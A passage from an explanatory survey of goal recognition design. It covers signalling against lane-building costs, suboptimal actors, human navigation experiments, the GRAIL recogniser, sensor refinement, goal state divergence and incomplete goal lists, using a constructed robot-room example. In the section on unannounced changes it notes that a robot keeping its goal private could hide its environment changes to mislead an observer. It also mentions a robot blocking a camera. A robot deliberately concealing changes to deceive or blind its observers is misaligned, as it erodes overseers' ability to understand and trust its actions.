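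The result also depends on the same person watching every time. If a new observer watched each Driverlog task, the redesign would prevent the full 0.66 of surprise per task at a recurring cost of 0.18, and would remain worthwhile for any number of tasks.

### How many trips pay for the lanes

The distinction between initial and recurring costs applies to goal recognition too, but familiarity mostly doesn't reduce the costs there. A customer who has seen the robot go round the tables many times will stop finding it odd. The person in the doorway still has to work out the robot's goal, because it may be new on each trip. Someone who has to clear a box away from the dock needs to know about the hundredth trip to the dock as much as the first. The total benefit of an early signal therefore keeps growing with the number of trips.

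In the corridor room with better grip, a trip costs 7 and the robot's goal stays hidden for five steps on average. Suppose the robot can pause at the entrance and flash a light once for the window or twice for the dock, which adds 0.5 to the cost of the trip. Separate lanes would reveal the goal just as early, at no extra cost per trip, but they cost c to build. (Here c is the full building cost, not the share per trip used earlier.) After n trips, the robot has spent 0.5n on signals, so the lanes are cheaper when:

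0.5n > c, or n > 2c

If the lanes cost as much as 100 steps of travel, they pay for themselves after 200 trips. The answer changes considerably if the robot has a cheaper or more expensive way to show its goal:

| Way of showing the goal | Extra cost per trip | 20 trips | 200 trips | 400 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the private route | 3 | 60 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Signal on every trip | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
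| Signal only on trips to the dock | 0.25 on average | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Build separate lanes for 100 | none | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without a light, the robot can still reveal its goal by taking its private route, at a cost of 10 instead of 7. The lanes then recover their cost after 34 trips. With a light, it can halve the cost of signalling by flashing only when it is going to the dock, provided the observer knows that no flash means the window. If only one trip in ten went to the dock, the average signalling cost would fall to 0.05 per trip, and the lanes would need 2,000 trips to recover their cost.

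Lanes may also have running costs. If a signal costs s per trip and the lanes add m to each trip, for cleaning or a slightly longer route, the condition becomes:

n > c / (s − m), provided that s > m

With s = 0.5 and m = 0.2, lanes that cost 100 recover their cost after 334 trips. A redesign never recovers its cost if m is at least as large as s, as it would be if the redesign forced an awkward detour.

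The designer also has to estimate how long the layout will stay useful. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance after each trip that someone moves the dock and the lanes no longer lead to the right places. The lanes then last 100 trips on average and save 50 steps of signalling, so they aren't worth 100 steps to set up. A robot that signals can adapt more easily, by adding a third flash for a new goal. In their work on explicability, Kulkarni and colleagues similarly note that a single set of modifications may not suit every task, so the best solution may be to redesign for some tasks and rely on the robot's behaviour for the rest.

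Sometimes neither option is worthwhile. If w is again the value of telling the observer one step sooner, a hidden goal costs 5w per trip, so a signal that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only when w is above 0.1. Below that, the designer should compare the cost of the lanes with the cost of leaving the goal hidden. At w = 0.05, for instance, a hidden goal costs 0.25 per trip, so the lanes are worth building only for more than 4c trips.

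All these comparisons assume that the robot will signal. If it follows an optimal plan regardless of the observer, the designer can't rely on clearer behaviour. Kulkarni and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest choosing modifications that reduce the worst inexplicability score among the robot's optimal plans. Goal recognition design already takes this approach to hidden goals by minimising wcd.

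## What if the observer's picture of the agent is wrong?

A low wcd guarantees that the observer will recognise the goal early only if the agent follows a plan the observer considers possible. A real robot may plan badly, pass through places the observer can't see, use a path the observer thinks is closed, or head for somewhere the observer never considered. The observer may then stay undecided for longer than the wcd, or become sure of the wrong goal.

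### Actors that sometimes choose badly

Most work on stochastic goal recognition design assumes that actors follow optimal policies. Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, allow a policy to include up to u suboptimal actions. A suboptimal action counts once for each state in which the policy prescribes it, even if it fails and the actor must repeat it. Wayllace and Yeoh first tried listing the best k policies, but such lists fill up with policies that differ only in states the actor never reaches. Their program also discards any policy whose cost is more than five times the optimum.

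Below that ceiling, u limits how many bad choices an actor makes but not how much they matter. In the corridor room with its original slippery floor, a robot with u = 1 may make one bad choice at the start by entering the corridor instead of taking its private route. Once it has crossed the first cell, carrying on is its best option, so it makes no more bad choices. That single mistake raises wcd from 0 to 10.

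Mistakes also make wcd harder to compute. Suppose the first action takes the actor to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. One permitted policy goes from s₁ to its goal through s₂, and another goes from s₂ to its goal through s₁. An algorithm that merges all permitted policies into one augmented MDP can create a loop in which the actor moves between s₁ and s₂ forever. This makes wcd infinite, although no single permitted policy contains the loop. Labelling each action with the policies that contain it removes the loop, but the result can still be too high for the same reason as the 2017 measure. Wayllace and Yeoh therefore evaluate each policy separately, as Wayllace did in her thesis. They group policies that have the same ambiguous part, so each group needs only one calculation.

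The number of policies grows quickly with the number of mistakes allowed. If a policy covers 20 states with one inferior action in each, there are 20 ways to make one mistake and 190 ways to make two. The experiments used 39 instances with between 12 and 527,866 permitted policies. Each run could take up to 52 hours. When the observer could see everything, removing one action reduced wcd in 20 instances when u was 1 and in 16 when u was 2. With up to three removals, the figures were 23 and 19. In the Room domain, where one action can lead to as many as six states, only the smallest instance finished.

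Designers who allow for the actor's mistakes can find improvements they would miss if they assumed the actor was optimal. In one of Wayllace and Yeoh's examples, a designer who assumes an optimal actor would change nothing, while one who allows for mistakes would remove two actions and lower wcd from 1.5 to 1.1. The removals do no harm if the actor turns out to be optimal. However, Wayllace and Yeoh warn that a redesign may not help if the actor never follows the policies that determine wcd, or if the model of the actor is wrong in some other way.

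Their designer removes actions or improves sensors but never shortens a trip, so applying the result to a robot that redesigns its own room is an inference. Better grip in the corridor would help the observer if u = 1, as it did when the robot tolerated small detours, but it would hide an optimal robot's goal. A robot therefore can't tell whether better grip will help the observer unless it knows how reliably it plans. Blocking the slippery corridor would bring wcd back to 0 if u = 1 and would not lengthen an optimal robot's trips, but it would rule out the shorter trips that better grip makes possible.

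### Testing redesigned rooms on people

A limit on the number of mistakes suits a nearly optimal actor, but people often depart from the shortest route in systematic ways. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, the 2024 version of Kasumba and colleagues' paper, reports two experiments on how much these departures matter.

In the first, 200 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each played 15 navigation games on 6 by 6 grids with random starts, goals and blocked cells. Players moved up, down, left or right to reach the goal. Kasumba and colleagues trained a small neural network on about 70,000 decisions by 160 of the players to predict a player's next move from the layout. The network correctly predicted 84 per cent of moves by 20 other players, compared with 71 per cent for a model that assumed players took the shortest path.

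The second experiment started from 30 random grids and compared four versions of each:

- the original grid
- a redesign by greedy search, using the learned model of human behaviour
- a redesign by the learned wcd predictor, assuming that people take shortest paths
- a redesign by the learned wcd predictor, using the learned model of human behaviour

Each worker saw only one of these versions of the 30 grids and received a random goal in each grid. Kasumba and colleagues then compared pairs of workers with different goals and counted the actions they shared. For both versions of their own method, the lowest quarter of comparisons had no shared actions. Overall, workers' actions overlapped least in the grids from the version with the learned human model. A Bayesian recogniser given only the first part of each trip also inferred goals most accurately in those grids.

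The direction of the result is encouraging, but its size is harder to judge, because the paper's text gives no figures for the improvement in recognition and leaves them to charts. The recogniser also took its probabilities from the learned human model, which may have favoured the grids designed with that model. The designer could make up to 20 changes to a grid of only 36 cells, far more than most householders would accept. And the workers saw only their own goal, while the other goal appeared as a blocked cell. They had no reason to think about an observer, so the experiment tests unaware actors rather than people who want to communicate or conceal a goal. (The main text also gives 200 workers for each experiment, whereas an appendix gives 200 in total.)

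Unlike these designers, a robot that redesigns its own room can predict its routes by running its own planner on each possible layout, so it doesn't need 70,000 examples. If the human results carry over, which this study didn't test, the robot should evaluate each layout using the routes it will take, including any odd habits, instead of the shortest ones. The observer still needs to know those habits to benefit from them.

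### Learning an actor's habits

An observer can learn an agent's habits by watching earlier trips. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes someone who walks either to a grocery to the north-east or to a workplace to the south-east. A shortest route to either place can start by going east. But this person likes to go to the grocery through a park to the north, so an observer who knows this and sees the person walk east should expect the workplace.

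GRAIL learns one policy for each candidate goal from recorded trips to that goal, without assuming that the trips were efficient. Given part of a new trip, it compares each policy's predicted actions with the observed ones and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning the policies. The simplest, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the recorded action in each state. The other two, GAIL and AIRL, train a policy until a second program can't distinguish its trips from the recorded ones. AIRL also learns a reward function that would explain the recorded trips.

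One test recreated the grocery example on a 9-by-9 grid. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time after seeing 20 to 40 per cent of the trip. The Q-learning recogniser from *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, which learns by trial and error how good each action is for each goal, had an F1 score between about 0.3 and 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 1 means perfect recognition.

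The advantage shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when the actor had no such preference between routes. In the "wasteful" trips below, the actor followed a sensible path but turned round on the spot before every action.

| Trips | Candidate goals | Share of trip seen | Q-learning | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
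| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With two goals and little evidence, assuming efficient behaviour worked slightly better even on the wasteful trips. Scores with two goals also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations above 0.3 for Q-learning and behavioural cloning. Elhadad and colleagues created all the habits and mistakes artificially, so these tests don't measure how well GRAIL would recognise the goals of real pedestrians.

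In the grocery example, a designer who considers only shortest routes would find a long ambiguous path and might put up a barrier to shorten it. But an observer who knows about the park can already distinguish the two trips from the first step, so the barrier would achieve nothing.

Elhadad and colleagues assume that the environment's dynamics stay fixed, so their study doesn't cover a robot that keeps rearranging its room. Trips recorded in the old room may be a poor guide to the new one, because the robot's best routes have changed. Behavioural cloning needed seven recorded trips per goal on the small grid, or 42 for six goals. If the robot moved the furniture every ten trips, an observer who relied on such records might never collect enough before the room changed again.

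### Observers who can't see everything

An observer may know exactly how the actor plans and still miss much of what it does. *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, Keren and colleagues, 2020) models an observer that can't see actions and sees states only through a sensor model N, which assigns an observation N(s) to every state s. States with the same observation look identical, so the observer notices something only when the observation changes. It can rule out a goal only if no actor with that goal could have produced the same sequence of changes.

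In their main example, an actor with goal g₀ tries to reach place A on the way to its goal, and one with goal g₁ tries to reach place B. The first lands where it intended 90 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. An actor that lands in the wrong place has to cross to the other one. The observer cannot tell A from B, so it learns the goal only when the actor reaches it. An actor with goal g₁ takes 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2 steps on average, including the step that reveals the goal.

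The observer can do better with a sensor that distinguishes A from B. An actor that crosses from A to B must want g₁, and one that crosses from B to A must want g₀, so the second step now always reveals the goal and the average falls from 2.2 to 2. Wayllace and colleagues call this kind of change sensor refinement. It separates states that used to look alike without merging any that looked different. Like the extra sensor in the airport hall, it leaves the actor's options unchanged.

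The experiments covered 40 instances in five domains, including a computer network where an attacker is trying to reach certain files. Sensor refinement reduced wcd in 78.9 per cent of cases and action removal in 56.8 per cent. The largest reductions were from 79 to 38 with sensor refinement and from 79 to 48 with action removal. Allowing both kinds of change gave a lower wcd than either alone in 15.8 per cent of cases.

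This comparison favours sensors somewhat, because Wayllace and colleagues had themselves limited what the observer could see, for example by giving up to four neighbouring grid cells the same observation. Refining sensors cannot help where the observer can already see every state. Still, when Wayllace and Yeoh tested suboptimal actors with u = 1, refining a single state reduced wcd in 18 instances, and in 12 of these it worked as well as perfect sensors everywhere would have.

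Neither study lets the actor choose the sensors, but the results suggest that a robot should check what the observer can see before it relies on a layout to reveal its goal. For example, separate lanes in the gripped corridor are useless if the camera can't tell them apart, because the observer has to wait until the robot leaves the fork. A sensor at the entrance to one lane would restore their full benefit without lengthening any trip. The robot could also block the camera's view by accident, for instance by pushing a bookcase in front of it to clear its own path.

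### Changes the observer doesn't know about

When the agent changes its own environment, the observer may not know that anything has changed. Suppose the robot removes a chair that the person can't see from the doorway. This opens a four-move route to the window that shares its first three moves with the route to the dock. The old route to the window took seven moves and started in another direction. The person still believes the chair is there, and at first considers the window and the dock equally likely goals.

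Dragan and Srinivasa's formula predicts what the person would conclude by counting detours as evidence against a goal. To the person, each move towards the dock seems to add two steps to a trip to the window, one away from the robot's starting point and one back, so after three moves the apparent detour is six steps.

| Shared moves so far | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the dock, chair believed in place | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
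| Probability of the dock, chair known to be gone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The robot then reaches the window on its fourth move. The uninformed person is almost certain of the wrong goal until the last moment, whereas someone who knew about the chair would have stayed undecided. The wcd of the new room is 3 in both cases, because the calculation assumes that the observer knows the layout.

Work on environment design usually assumes that the observer knows about each change to the environment, even when the observer is mistaken about the agent. In *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024) study a person who has the wrong idea of what a robot can do. Their method applies every modification to both the robot's model and the person's, so the person automatically learns of each change.

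The chair example is constructed, not a published result, but it suggests that a robot trying to be understood should announce its changes to the environment. The announcement may also be evidence of the robot's goal, just as seeing it push a chair was. A robot trying to keep its goal private has reason to hide its changes, which would let it mislead the observer without taking a longer route.

### Knowing the goal but not the result

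In Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan's work, the person knows the robot's goal, having assigned it, but is wrong about what the world will look like afterwards. In their example, someone asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps and expects it to use a watering can. The robot technically achieves its goal by watering the plants with a hose, but it also wets the lamps and starts a fire.

Sikes (2025), in *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, a master's thesis that develops this work, measures the mismatch by comparing two lists of facts. One describes the final state that the person expects and the other the state that the robot reaches. The goal state divergence is the set of facts that appear on only one of the lists:

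GSD = (expected facts not achieved) ∪ (achieved facts not expected)

The designer may not know which plan the person has in mind, so Sikes calculates bounds on the number of facts in this set. The upper bound comes from the pair of plans, one in the person's model and one in the robot's, whose results differ most, and the lower bound comes from the pair whose results differ least. A planner finds each bound by solving one combined problem. It completes a plan in the person's model, then one in the robot's, and then compares the results fact by fact. If every match carries a very large penalty, the optimal solution has as few matches as possible and gives the upper bound. Putting the same penalty on mismatches instead gives the lower bound.

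Sikes also approximates the divergence as the upper bound minus the lower bound, but this difference only measures how uncertain the designer is. If both bounds were 5, the difference would be 0, but the divergence would still be 5.

The design algorithm looks for the smallest set of changes to the initial state that reduces the lower bound to 0 and keeps the upper bound within a chosen limit. In the greenhouse, moving the hose further away makes an efficient robot less likely to use it, but the upper bound doesn't change, because it covers every possible plan, however inefficient. Only removing the hose or making it inaccessible rules out its use. In tests on five planning domains, Sikes and colleagues' algorithm found suitable designs about 1.5 to 5 times as fast as a program that tried the possible designs one by one. These figures don't measure how well the changes matched real people's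 expectations.

Goal state divergence and goal recognisability measure different things. Sikes compares only the final states of a person and a robot who share a known goal, whereas goal recognisability depends on how soon the robot's route reveals an unknown one. A robot that goes to the dock through the gripped corridor may leave the room as everyone expected, with a divergence of 0, even though its goal stayed hidden for five steps. Another robot may reveal its goal with its first step but then knock over a vase, leaving the room in a state nobody expected.

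Sikes leaves the changes to an outside designer, who makes them before the robot starts. If the robot makes them itself without telling anyone, they become part of the unexpected result. Suppose the person expects the chair to be by the wall, but the robot has left it by the door. The push alone then adds two facts to the divergence, because "chair by the wall" is only on the expected list and "chair by the door" is only on the actual list. The robot could avoid this by putting the chair back, but an ER-UMD calculation would leave out the effort that takes. This is an inference from the definition, since Sikes never models a modification as a surprise.

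### Goals that aren't on the list

All these methods also assume that the observer's list of possible goals includes the actor's real goal. Elhadad and colleagues call this a limitation of GRAIL and suggest that an observer without a complete list would need ways to notice unfamiliar behaviour and propose new goals.

Suppose the person in the doorway considers only the window and the dock as possible goals, but the robot is going to a bookcase. The person expects a robot to take the best step towards its goal 90 per cent of the time and otherwise to choose equally among the other three directions. The robot takes three steps that suit the dock but not the window, then turns and walks away from both. After the first three steps, the person is more than 99.9 per cent sure of the dock. Each later step is very unlikely for a robot heading for the dock, but just as unlikely for one heading for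 the window. Bayes' rule compares only the goals the person considers, so the person stays equally sure of the dock however far the robot walks away from it.

A third option, "somewhere else", allows the person to notice the mistake. Give it a prior probability of 10 per cent, divide the rest equally between the window and the dock, and assume that a robot with an unknown goal is equally likely to move in any of the four directions:

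| Steps away from both listed goals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "somewhere else" | 0.5% | 3% | 21% | 67% | 94% |

The person now needs to see three or four odd steps before changing their mind. A higher prior for "somewhere else" would shorten this delay, but it would also make the person slower to trust ordinary behaviour. The person can learn from the extra option only that the list is incomplete, not that the robot wants the bookcase.

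When an actor redesigns its own environment, a layout meant to help the observer can mislead one whose list of goals is incomplete. This too is an inference from a constructed case, in which the bookcase is not on the observer's list and the best way to it is through the gripped corridor and past the dock. With one shared corridor, the observer has no reason to favour either listed goal before the fork, but with separate lanes, the robot enters the dock's lane, and an observer who trusts the design is certain from the first step that it is heading for the dock. The robot could prevent this by telling the observer about the bookcase or giving the bookcase its own lane, but only if the robot knew which goals were on the observer's list.
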